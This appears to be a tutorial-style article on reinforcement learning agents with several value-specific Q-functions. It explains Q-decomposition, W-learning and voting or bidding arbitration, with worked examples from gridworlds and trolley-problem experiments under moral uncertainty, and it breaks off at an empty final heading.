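# Voting and bidding among value-specific action-value functions in reinforcement learning agents

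## An agent with several value functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The standard agent has a single reward signal and a single estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. An agent can also have several such estimates for each action, one for each value it is meant to serve, such as finding food and avoiding danger, or following each of two rival moral theories. Different actions will sometimes score highest on different values, and the agent can carry out only one. It therefore needs a rule for choosing an action based on all the estimates, and most of the rules researchers have tried are forms of bidding or voting.

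### States, actions and Q-functions

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy specifies, for each state, the action the agent takes or a probability for each action.

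Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, used a small world that shows all of this. A bunny lives on a five-by-five grid with food and a wolf. The state is the position of all three, and the actions are one-square moves north, south, east or west. Finding food brings a reward of 1.0, and every step without food brings −0.1, to represent growing hunger. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which Simpkins and Isbell set to 0.9.

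Suppose the food lies two squares to the east. If the bunny steps east and then keeps going east, the next two steps are worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8. If it steps west first and only then turns east, they are worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.19. These two numbers are values of a Q-function, or action-value function, cut off after two steps to keep the sums short. The full definition is

Q(s,a) = E( r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ), with s₀ = s and a₀ = a,

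where E stands for the average over chance and the agent follows some stated policy after its first action. The policy is part of the definition. The same first step east is worth less if the agent is going to wander off afterwards.

An agent can learn a Q-function from experience by moving its old estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, towards what the latest step suggests. The two standard updates are

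Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) )

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached. Q-learning updates with the value of the best action b in s′, and Sarsa with the value of the action a′ that the agent takes next. The choice between them is mostly a technical matter for an agent with one Q-function, but it matters more for an agent with several, because Q-learning's maximum assumes that the same value will also pick the next action, even though another value may pick it. This error is known as the illusion of control.

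### Why keep the values apart

Simpkins and Isbell's world also contains a wolf. A second reward, for a part of the agent called AvoidWolf, is −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. Suppose the wolf will reach the food at the same moment as the bunny. For AvoidWolf, going east is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.8, and going west is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. There are several reasons not to simply add the two rewards together and learn one Q-function for the total.

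One advantage of using a separate Q-function for each value is that each covers fewer states. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single Q-function that depends on all three positions must cover 15,625 states. The food Q-function depends only on the positions of the bunny and the food, and the wolf Q-function only on those of the bunny and the wolf, so each covers 625.

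Another reason to keep separate value functions is that the goals conflict, and a total hides the conflict. Humphrys pointed out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that Q-values measure how much better one action is than another, and that agents normally discard this information once they find the best action. Kept separately for each value, the same numbers show which actions that value can give up with little loss and which it cannot. Goals may also come and go. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) use the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where requests arrive at any time and lapse when a cat wanders off. If each request has its own policy, the agent can add or remove a policy and carry on. An observer can also see at any moment which request the robot is serving.

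There is some evidence that separation also helps learning. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, studied agents that must keep several internal variables in balance, as an animal does with its bodily needs. They compared an agent that used one deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) with an agent that had a separate Q-learner for each variable. The divided agent needed very little exploration imposed from outside, learned from fewer samples and coped better with disturbances unlike those in training.

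*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, which proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar reward cannot account for some aspects of biological and computational intelligence, and that building general AI on one carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour even where it works. Learning a separate Q-function for each value does not by itself address these risks. If the agent learns its Q-functions with Sarsa and only adds them up with fixed weights, the result is equivalent to learning one Q-function on the weighted sum of the rewards, so separation changes behaviour only if the agent combines the Q-functions in some other way.

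Simpkins and Isbell had a different motive, which came from software engineering. They wanted programmers to be able to write a part such as FindFood and combine it with someone else's AvoidWolf without modifying either. Each programmer's rewards will be consistent within one part, but different programmers may use different scales. In the example above, the two Q-functions happen to cancel exactly, with totals of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for east and −0.19 + 0.19 = 0 for west. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten changes the totals to −7.2 and 1.71, so the bunny goes west. Multiplying FindFood's by ten instead makes it go east. Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of such scaling by multiplying AvoidWolf's reward by ten, to imitate a part from another author. The agent that adds Q-values settled at a clearly lower score than before, on a measure that gave 1 for food, 0.5 for an uneventful step and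 0 for meeting the wolf.

### Credence and the problem of scale

The units are harder to set when the values are moral theories. Utilitarians judge an action by how much well-being it produces for everyone, while deontologists judge it by rules, and many of them consider causing harm worse than failing to prevent it. A designer who does not know which theory is right can give each a credence, the probability that it is right, with the credences summing to one. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) took the credences as fixed in advance, based on either the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people concerned.

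Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, lean towards the survey and treat a credence as the share of a population that endorses a theory. They also argue that credences should change with the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast about a military blockade, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to make that forecast well, so utilitarianism should get less weight in judging that option.

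Writers on moral uncertainty call the score a theory gives to an action its choiceworthiness. In a reinforcement learning agent it plays the part of the reward r_i. With C_i for the credence in theory i, the obvious way to combine theories is to train the agent on

R(s,a,s′) = C₁ r₁(s,a,s′) + C₂ r₂(s,a,s′) + …

which goes by the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness. If all the theories measure in the same units, this is ordinary reinforcement learning and there is little more to say. But a theory's preferences do not settle its units. Multiply all its rewards by the same positive number and it still ranks every action, and every gamble between outcomes, exactly as before. As Ecoffet and Lehman put it, a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get undue weight against one measured in "utils".

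Ecoffet and Lehman showed the effect in a grid version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander instead. Under utilitarianism, all harm counts, so doing nothing scores −X and switching scores −1. Under deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts, so doing nothing scores 0 and switching scores −1. In a second version, "boosted" deontology, switching scores −10. Both versions of deontology rank doing nothing above switching, and since these are the only two outcomes, they represent the same preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on the credence-weighted sum with each version, drawing X between 1 and 10. The actions the agents took across combinations of X and credence differed greatly between the two versions.

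A little algebra shows why. Let C be the credence in utilitarianism and k the size of the deontological penalty. The weighted sum favours switching when

C (X − 1) > (1 − C) k.

With five people on the track and k = 1, the agent throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. With k = 10, that credence must exceed 0.71. An agent with evenly split credence therefore throws the switch when k = 1 but not when k = 10, where it would stand by for any X below eleven. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once, which would be weak evidence for a noisy result, but the inequality predicts this shift without any training.

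Researchers disagree about whether the tenfold penalty is only a change of units. Szabo and Modgil, following earlier philosophical work, hold that the stakes can be higher under one theory than under another. An absolute ban on torture may carry ten times the utilitarian penalty because torture is that much worse under that theory, in which case shrinking the number misrepresents it. Ecoffet and Lehman hold that there is no fact about which of their two versions of deontology is correct, because utilitarianism counts the people harmed while deontology measures how far the agent caused the harm. They allow that a common scale might exist but be difficult to find, and that one could try to elicit it from human experts. Until one is found, they propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers, a principle they call Proportional Say. Theories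 that share a scale can first be combined into one weighted sum, which leaves the problem only for the rest.

### Bidding and voting

The arbitrator is the part of the agent that makes the final selection. In a bidding procedure, each value submits its preferred action and a single number, the bid, and the arbitrator executes the highest bidder's action. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) described an early scheme of this type, in which Q-learners inside one robot compete for control. In Shabadi and Mallik's cat feeder, the winner keeps control for a set number of steps before the next round of bids.

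In a voting procedure, each value supplies a number for *every* action. The arbitrator adds these up, usually after weighting them by credence if the values are moral theories, and executes the action with the largest total. The simplest version uses the Q-values themselves as votes:

Q_joint(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + …

Other versions instead use rankings, rescaled Q-values or, in Nash voting, votes that draw on each theory's limited budget.

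The difference shows up as soon as the bunny has a third option. Let there be a square two steps to the north where food turns up half the time and the wolf one time in ten. With the same rewards and the same two-step horizon, the Q-values are:

| First step | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| West | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| North | 0.305 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

FindFood ranks east first and AvoidWolf ranks west first, so a bidding agent goes east or west, depending on which function wins. A voting agent that adds the Q-values goes north, but only while the two functions' units match. If AvoidWolf's column is multiplied by ten, west totals 1.71 and north 1.215, so the agent no longer goes north.

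Five tests help in comparing procedures of either kind.

- *Scale invariance*: the chosen action does not change when somebody multiplies all of one value's rewards by a positive constant.
- *Stakes sensitivity*: a value has more influence in decisions where it has more to gain or lose.
- *Irrelevant alternatives*: adding an action that the agent does not choose should not change which of the other actions it chooses.
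- *Strategic exaggeration*: a value should not be able to gain influence by reporting a stronger preference than it has.
- *Compromise*: the agent can choose an action that no value ranks first but that all of them find acceptable.

A procedure can be both scale-invariant and stakes-sensitive. Scale invariance concerns multiplying one value's rewards by the same factor in every situation, while stakes sensitivity concerns differences between situations. In the trolley world, putting more people on the track raises the stakes for utilitarianism, while boosting deontology rescales all of its rewards. But deontology penalizes only one thing there, so its rewards alone cannot show whether −10 reflects a different unit or a graver wrong. A longer run of decisions, some trivial and some serious, gives an arbitrator other deontological rewards to compare with the −10.

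Adding raw Q-values does fairly well on most of the list. It responds to stakes, it finds the northern compromise, and an extra action does no harm as long as the other actions' Q-values don't change. It fails on scale, which also makes it vulnerable to exaggeration, because overstating all of a value function's preferences tenfold has the same effect on the sum as using units ten times smaller.

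## What a value function should predict when it does not control the agent

Every Q-value in the bunny's table depends on what the bunny does after its first step. East scored −0.80 for AvoidWolf because the calculation assumed the bunny would continue east, onto the square where the wolf would be. If AvoidWolf could choose the second step, the bunny would step east and then turn away, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If FindFood could choose it, the bunny would continue to the food, so FindFood's score for east stays at 0.80. With these scores, east totals 0.99 and beats every other first step. But the bunny cannot both reach the food and turn away from it. Continuing is worth 0.80 to FindFood and −0.80 to AvoidWolf, while turning away is worth −0.19 and 0.19. The true total is 0 either way, so the bunny would have done better to step north, which was worth 0.396.

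A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of Q-values before any bidding or voting starts. Q-learning produces own-control Q-values, which predict the future reward for value i if the agent chose all later actions to maximize that reward. Sarsa produces policy-following Q-values, which predict the future reward for value i under the policy the agent actually follows.

### Q-decomposition

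Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out which learning rule to use when the arbitrator adds Q-values, a design they call Q-decomposition. The agent arrives at the policy that is best for the total reward if every value's Q-function learns with Sarsa, but its behaviour is suboptimal if they all learn with Q-learning. Russell and Zimdars illustrated these results in two domains that require coordinated behaviour, racing and scheduling (as identified by Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*).

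The reason Sarsa works is that averages add up. Let the total reward be r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with fixed positive weights, and let the agent follow some policy π. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

Q^π(s,a) = Σ w_i Q_i^π(s,a),

a result that *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves in full. The same thing happens during learning. Adding up the corrections that Sarsa makes to each Q-function gives

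Σ w_i ( r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′) − Q_i(s,a) ) = r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

The right-hand side is the correction Sarsa would make to a single Q-function for the total reward. The terms combine because a′, the action the agent takes next, is the same in all of them. An arbitrator that picks the largest sum therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary Sarsa agent, and the known results about Sarsa apply to it. Under a fixed policy, Sarsa learns only the values of that policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* sets out a 1998 result by Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári on what Sarsa needs to reach the optimum. The agent must keep exploring forever while its choices become greedy in the limit, and its learning rate must shrink suitably.

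With Q-learning, each value's target contains its own maximum:

r + γ Σ w_i max_b Q_i(s′,b) ≥ r + γ max_b Σ w_i Q_i(s′,b).

The left side can use a different action b to maximize each value's Q-function, while the right side must use the same action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every value, so the summed Q-values are too high for states from which the values will later disagree about the best action. The error comes entirely from later steps. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that adding individually optimal Q-functions is exact when the task lasts one step, but that this does not carry over to longer tasks.

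Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa, in the same year (GM stands for "greatest mass", meaning the largest total). Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the results. Sprague and Ballard objected that policies optimised separately might not perform well once merged, and proposed learning each goal's values in the context of the whole task.

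The proof covers only arbitrators that add Q-values with fixed weights. With another voting rule, on-policy Q-values still forecast what the agent will do, but the agent may not be maximising any single total. Each change in the policy changes the Q-values, which can change the votes and so the policy again.

### Lying for nothing

The illusion of control can make an agent act in a way that serves none of its values. Suppose an agent can tell a lie, which scores −1 under deontology and 0 under utilitarianism. It can push someone only after lying, and pushing scores +9 under utilitarianism and −12 under deontology. Everything else scores 0, there is no discounting, and the two theories have equal weight.

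| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (own-control) | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Lie (policy-following) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Do not lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, after lying | 9 | −12 | −3 |
| Do not push, after lying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With own-control Q-values, the agent lies, because 9 − 1 is positive. It then does not push, because 9 − 12 is negative. The lie therefore yields 0 for utilitarianism and −1 for deontology. The 9 in the first row is the value if the push follows, and the −1 is the value if it does not, so no possible future has both. With policy-following Q-values, both entries reflect that the agent will not push, so it does not lie.

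This result does not depend on equal weights. With credence C in utilitarianism and 1 − C in deontology, the own-control agent lies if 9C > 1 − C, or C above 0.10, but pushes only if 9C > 12(1 − C), or C above 0.57. Between these values, it lies but does not push, so the lie achieves nothing. The policy-following agent lies only if 9C > 13(1 − C), or C above 0.59, and then pushes. Between 0.57 and 0.59, the own-control agent lies and pushes even though the two acts together have a negative weighted total, because it has already lied when it decides whether to push and so no longer counts the lie against pushing.

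Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on a similar problem called the guard trolley, a variant of their trolley world. The agent can save the X people by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it must first lie to the guard protecting him. The lie is again neutral under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is wrong, though far less wrong than the push. When the theories learned by Q-learning, the agent lied and then failed to push for many combinations of X and credence. Ecoffet and Lehman's explanation, which matches the arithmetic above, is that the utilitarian vote for lying was too strong because it was based on the agent going on to push the man. Deontology then won the second vote unless the credence in utilitarianism was particularly high.

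When Ecoffet and Lehman switched to a Sarsa-style target, r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′) with a′ chosen by the shared policy, the agent almost never lied for nothing. They attribute the few remaining cases to minor instabilities in training, since an agent near the boundary between doing nothing and pushing needs very precise Q-values to avoid the pointless lie. Their agents used variance voting, which rescales each theory's Q-values before adding them, so a common scale does not remove the illusion of control. Nash voting, which gives theories vote budgets, also largely avoided the pointless lie, except in a version that charged for votes quadratically.

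### Agents that stall between goals

Own-control Q-values can also make an agent wait forever. Laroche and colleagues give a minimal example with two values, each with one goal. The goals are worth r₁ and r₂, and reaching either one ends the episode. The agent can go for the first goal, go for the second, or wait. Waiting scores γr₁ + γr₂, because each Q-function is computed as if the agent will go for that function's goal on the next step. If both goals are worth 1 and γ is 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and going for either goal scores 1. The agent therefore waits, and because waiting leaves it in the same state, it waits at every later step too.

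Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot decide between food and water. A coin toss would break the donkey's tie, but randomness does not help here because waiting scores strictly higher than going to either goal. It does help to use Q-values that predict returns under the agent's actual policy. If the agent always waits, it never receives a reward, so waiting is worth 0 and going to either goal is worth more.

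They call a state like this an attractor, and it can easily arise in a maze. Suppose the agent is against a wall, with a fruit two squares away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit moves the agent away from the other two, and scores γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall wastes a turn but leaves the agent just as close to all three, and scores 3γ². The second score is higher for every γ between 0.5 and 1, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

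Laroche and colleagues prove that a deterministic task has no attractors if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is 1/3, which makes the agent very short-sighted. Attractors also cannot occur if no action sets any value back by more than a wasted turn would. Scheduling tasks can meet this condition if each value concerns progress on one job, but navigation tasks generally do not.

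The test environment was Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of −10. Each possible fruit position had its own Q-function, which depended only on Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit was still there. With own-control Q-values and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, and the agent barely outscored a simple single-learner baseline. With policy-following Q-values and the same γ, the agent's scores were near-optimal, although it had some trouble with the last fruits.

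Own-control Q-values with γ = 0.4 did just as well, trained a little faster and tended to finish the game about 20 turns sooner. Heading for the nearest fruit is nearly optimal in this maze, so heavy discounting did little harm. It did more harm when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.0001, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9, so a little noise is enough to hide it. The policy-following agent outperformed the own-control agent even when the policy-following agent's noise had a hundred times the variance.

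Laroche and colleagues also tried Q-functions that assume all later actions will be random. Under random actions, the values for the separate rewards sum to the value of the total reward, so this method produces no attractors. An earlier system of this type had beaten Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games. But the assumption makes an agent too cautious, because a random walk near a ghost often runs into it. In Pac-Boy, this agent rarely ate all the fruit because it avoided ghosts that were still far away.

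### The case for own-control Q-values

Policy-following Q-values are harder to learn when each value has only a partial view of the state. Laroche and colleagues prove that these Q-values lead to the optimal policy if every Q-function covers the full state. The Q-functions in Pac-Boy did not, and FindFood's 625 states in the bunny's world leave out the wolf. The bunny will sometimes go for the food and sometimes run from the wolf, but FindFood's Q-function cannot distinguish the two situations, so it can only learn an average over them. A designer who separates the values to get smaller state spaces therefore generally loses the guarantee that Sarsa offered. However, Russell and Zimdars report that much smaller spaces are enough in some cases, and Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

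Own-control Q-values avoid this problem because they do not depend on the other values. As long as a value's own state representation is Markov, an off-policy learning method, which can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, will converge under any fixed arbitration rule. The learned Q-values also stay valid when a designer adds or removes a value or changes the weights, whereas policy-following Q-values go out of date with each such change. This matters for Simpkins and Isbell's aim of combining parts written by different programmers.

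Own-control values may also be easier to learn. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a five-by-five grid with five fruits. Some networks were trained to predict the optimal value of each state and others the own-control total. Exact optimal values would have led to much better play, but the networks trained on them did worse than those trained on the own-control total. The own-control total depends only on the distance to each fruit, while the optimal value depends on the best order in which to visit them all. The advantage of the simpler target tended to collapse as γ approached 1, because of attractors.

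Experience replay can look like a further argument for own-control Q-values. Agents with deep Q-networks usually store past steps in a memory and train on them repeatedly, which makes better use of each step. Q-learning is well suited to this. Plain Sarsa is not, because the next action in the memory came from an older policy. But the agent can instead work out, each time it replays a step, what the arbitrator would choose now. The target for value i becomes

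r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a*), where a* is the action b with the largest Σ w_j Q_j(s′,b).

The weighted sum of these targets is r + γ max_b Σ w_i Q_i(s′,b), the Q-learning target for the total reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses this method for a robot with a separate Q-function for each part of its reward. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) applies the same idea with a different off-policy algorithm, and notes that any form of Q-learning works in principle if the shared policy determines the target. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with Expected Sarsa, which averages over the policy's possible next actions, and again derives that policy from the summed Q-values. With targets like these, an agent can use experience replay and still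 avoid the illusion of control.

The successful agent that Dulberg and colleagues built summed the Q-values of four networks, one for each internal variable. They trained the networks with experience replay and a standard Q-learning loss, which implies that each network's target used the next action that network rated highest. This seems to be the combination of summed Q-values and separate Q-learning that Russell and Zimdars found to be suboptimal, but the agent still performed well. When the experimenters fixed one variable at an extreme level halfway through training, the four networks kept the other three variables in balance, while the single network did not clearly recover.

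The discount factor may partly explain the results. Dulberg and colleagues set it to 0.5 because that worked best for the single network. In both of Laroche and colleagues' examples with equal rewards, stalling begins only above 0.5. Smaller state spaces cannot explain the gains, since every network received the full input. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreement acts as exploration, because while the agent follows one network's preference, the others learn about places they would not have chosen.

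The comparison is also flawed because the two agents were maximising slightly different things. The single network was rewarded for reducing the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, while the four separate rewards add up to a reduction in the summed squares. Dulberg and colleagues did not test policy-following Q-values, so their results support separate Q-functions but do not show that own-control Q-functions are better than policy-following ones.

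Researchers still train value functions in isolation. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) proposes training a separate deep Q-network on each objective alone and letting users vote on how much weight each gets. The votes affect what the agent does next, but they are not used to train the networks. In the cat feeder, too, each policy pursues only its own request, but Shabadi and Mallik point out that a good bid depends on the competing goals as well as the current state. For example, moving towards a cat in one corner is worth little if another request is about to take the robot to the opposite corner.

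## W-learning, where the value with the most to lose chooses

W-learning is a bidding procedure in which each value learns how much it loses when another value's action is taken, and bids that amount. A value therefore bids little in states where little is at stake for it, and also in states where a lot is at stake but the current winner's action happens to suit it. Humphrys introduced the algorithm in 1995 for mobile robots with several goals. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compared it experimentally with other ways of sharing control, and Humphrys's doctoral thesis, which has the same title and date, sets out the theory in detail.

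### How a value learns its bid

Each value first learns an own-control Q-function by Q-learning. It also stores a number W_i(s), called its W-value, for every state s. One step of W-learning then goes as follows.

1. Each value i proposes the action a_i that has its highest Q-value in s.
2. The arbitrator finds the value k with the highest W-value, called the leader, and carries out a_k.
3. Every other value observes its own reward r_i and the new state s′, and updates its bid:

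W_i(s) ← (1 − α) W_i(s) + α [ Q_i(s,a_i) − ( r_i + γ max_b Q_i(s′,b) ) ]

4. The leader keeps its W-value as it was.

The term in square brackets is the loss, which is what the value predicted for its own action minus what it can expect now that the leader's action has been taken. If α is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, W_i(s) is the average of the losses so far. The update uses only r_i and s′, so a value needs no Q-value for the leader's action, and the values can even have different sets of actions.

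If the food is two squares east of the bunny and AvoidWolf leads and sends the bunny west, FindFood's loss is 0.99, because it predicted 0.80 for going east and can now expect only −0.19. If FindFood leads instead and the bunny steps east, AvoidWolf's loss is 0, because the update takes the maximum over next actions, as if AvoidWolf could turn the bunny round on the next step. W-learning therefore has the illusion of control built in. AvoidWolf's loss appears only one square later, where it is 0.1 − (−1.0) = 1.1 if the bunny continues to the food.

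The leader's W-value is not updated because a value loses nothing on average when its own action is executed. If it were updated, it would fall towards zero while the others rose towards their losses, until one of them took the lead. The new leader's W-value would then fall too, and the competition would never end. Humphrys also considered accumulating losses instead of averaging them, but then the losers' W-values grow without limit and overtake the leader's anyway.

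Freezing the bid creates a problem of its own. If a leader's W-value is too high for no good reason, the others can't catch up and nothing corrects it. This can happen if W-values start at random positive numbers, so Humphrys starts them at zero or below. It can also happen if a value suffers one unusually bad outcome, takes the lead on the strength of it and never updates again. For this case the thesis chooses the leader by lottery, giving value k the probability

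p(k) = e^(W_k(s)/T) / Σ_i e^(W_i(s)/T).

The temperature T starts fairly high, so every value has a reasonable chance of leading, and falls over time until the highest bid almost always wins. As a result, each value spends some time losing and averages several losses before the competition settles.

The leader eventually stops changing, at least when the losses are known exactly, because each new leader bids higher than the one it replaces and there are only finitely many losses to bid. For losses learned from chance outcomes, Humphrys offers only a sketch of a proof. The Q-functions also need to be roughly right before the W-values are meaningful. The 1995 version therefore multiplies the loss in the update by (1 − α_Q)^ω, where α_Q is the learning rate for the Q-value of the proposed action and ω is a positive number that sets the delay. The factor is close to zero while that Q-value is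 new and approaches one as it settles.

### Bidding the Q-value itself

There is a much simpler bid. Each value can bid the Q-value of the action it proposes, W_i(s) = Q_i(s,a_i), and skip the learning of W-values altogether. Humphrys calls this W=Q and gives a small example to show what can go wrong:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the values bid their Q-values, value 1 bids 1.1 and value 2 bids 0.9, so the agent takes action 1, which gives value 2 nothing. If they bid their losses, value 1 bids 0.1 and value 2 bids 0.9, so the agent takes action 2. Value 1 then gets 0.1 less than it would from action 1, and value 2 gets 0.9 more.

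A designer could make W=Q choose action 2 in this state by multiplying value 2's rewards by a constant c, but the same c can fail in other states. Suppose a second state reverses the roles, so that value 1 has Q-values of 0 and 0.9 and value 2 has 1.1 and 1.0. Action 2 is again the sensible choice. W=Q takes it in the first state only if 0.9c > 1.1, so c must be above 1.22, and in the second only if 1.1c < 0.9, so c must be below 0.82. No single c works for both, whereas W-learning takes action 2 in both states with no adjustment.

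A high Q-value also does not mean that a value has much to lose. In another of Humphrys's examples, a value has Q-values of 2.50, 2.49, 2.52 and 2.49 for its four actions. It bids 2.52 under W=Q, although it would lose only 0.03 if the worst action were taken. It could instead bid the difference between its best and worst Q-values, which Humphrys calls importance, but this overstates the loss if the rival's proposal is nearly as good as its own. For example, a value with Q-values of 10, 9 and 0 would bid 10 even when its only rival proposes the second action, in which case it would lose 1.

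### Two values and three

With two values, W-learning has a simple relation to adding up Q-values. Let value 1 propose a₁ and value 2 propose a₂, and suppose both have learned their losses exactly:

W₁ = Q₁(a₁) − Q₁(a₂)

W₂ = Q₂(a₂) − Q₂(a₁)

Value 1 wins if W₁ > W₂. Moving the negative terms across gives

Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₁) > Q₁(a₂) + Q₂(a₂).

So W-learning picks whichever of the two proposals has the larger summed Q-value. In Humphrys's example, the sums are 1.1 and 1.9. In the bunny's table, going north has the highest sum, but W-learning can't pick it because neither value proposes it.

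The relation does not hold with three values, because what a value loses depends on which of the others is leading. This is easy to see in negotiated W-learning, a variant for values that share the same actions, so that each can look up its Q-value for the leader's action without trying it out. At every step, the arbitrator picks a random first leader and gives it a bid of zero. Each other value computes its loss from the leader's action a_k, Q_i(s,a_i) − Q_i(s,a_k). If the largest loss exceeds the leader's bid, the value with that loss becomes the leader, with the loss as its bid, and the others compute their losses again. When no loss exceeds the leader's bid, the agent takes the leader's action.

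Consider three values with these Q-values:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Value 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Each value proposes the action that has the same number as the value. Action 3 has by far the highest sum, and no value would lose more than 2 if the agent took it.

- If value 1 leads first, value 2 loses 5 and value 3 loses 1. Value 2 takes over with a bid of 5. Under action 2 the others lose 3 and 4, which is not enough, so the agent takes action 2.
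- If value 2 leads first, value 3 loses 4 and takes over. The others then lose 2 and 1, so the agent takes action 3.
- If value 3 leads first, value 1 loses 2 and takes over. Value 2 then loses 5, takes over from value 1 and keeps the lead, so the agent takes action 2.

With a random first leader, the agent therefore takes action 2, which has the lowest sum, two times out of three. One of the two routes to it even starts from action 3. This happens because the leader's bid is frozen. Value 2 keeps the lead with a bid of 5, the amount it would lose under action 1, even though the rival that favored action 1 has dropped out and value 2 would lose only 1 under action 3.

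Ordinary W-learning has the same weakness, since it approximates this process from experience. In an example of Humphrys's own, the winning bid is 3 or 9 depending on who leads first, so even the winner is not always the value with the most to lose. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a chapter of an expanded version of the thesis, suggests that a slowly falling temperature makes a poor stopping point less likely. If the values share their actions, though, the chapter recommends skipping the negotiation and choosing the action that makes the largest loss as small as possible:

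min_a max_i [ Q_i(s,a_i) − Q_i(s,a) ]

In the three-value example, the largest losses are 5, 4 and 2, so this rule picks action 3. It also picks north for the bunny if we take the Q-values in the earlier table as given, because going north means a loss of 0.495 for FindFood and 0.099 for AvoidWolf, while going east or west means a loss of 0.99 for one of them.

The rule still differs from adding Q-values. Humphrys describes a state in which, with one action, one value loses 0.5 and two other values lose 0.01 each, while with another action, three values lose 0.3 each. The rule compares only the largest loss from each action, so it picks the second, although its total loss is 0.9 against 0.52 for the first.

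### Values that see only part of the state

Separate Q-functions are appealing largely because each can leave out whatever does not affect its own reward. W-values lack this advantage because a value's loss depends on what the leader does, and the leader's action may depend on information missing from that value's state representation.

Humphrys's example is a robot with one value for collecting dirt and another for finding fires. The fire value takes only the direction of the smoke as input. When the smoke is in direction 5, the dirt value sometimes moves the robot towards it and sometimes away from it, depending on where the dirt is. The fire value cannot distinguish these situations, so it bids its average loss over both. If it loses 1 in half the cases and nothing in the rest, it bids 0.5 every time, and a dirt value that bids 0.7 wins even when the fire value stands to lose 1.

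Limited senses can also make a W-value negative, which means that a value does better when it loses. Humphrys found this in a small world where an ant collects food, carries it to a nest and avoids predators. The food value is rewarded when the ant picks up food, but the ant can carry only one piece at a time. The food value has no input for the nest's location, so it cannot learn how to free the ant to pick up another piece. The nest value can get the ant home, so when the ant was carrying food, all the food value's bids fell below zero and the nest value took over. Together, the two values made the ant forage, although neither was rewarded for foraging.

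### The house robot

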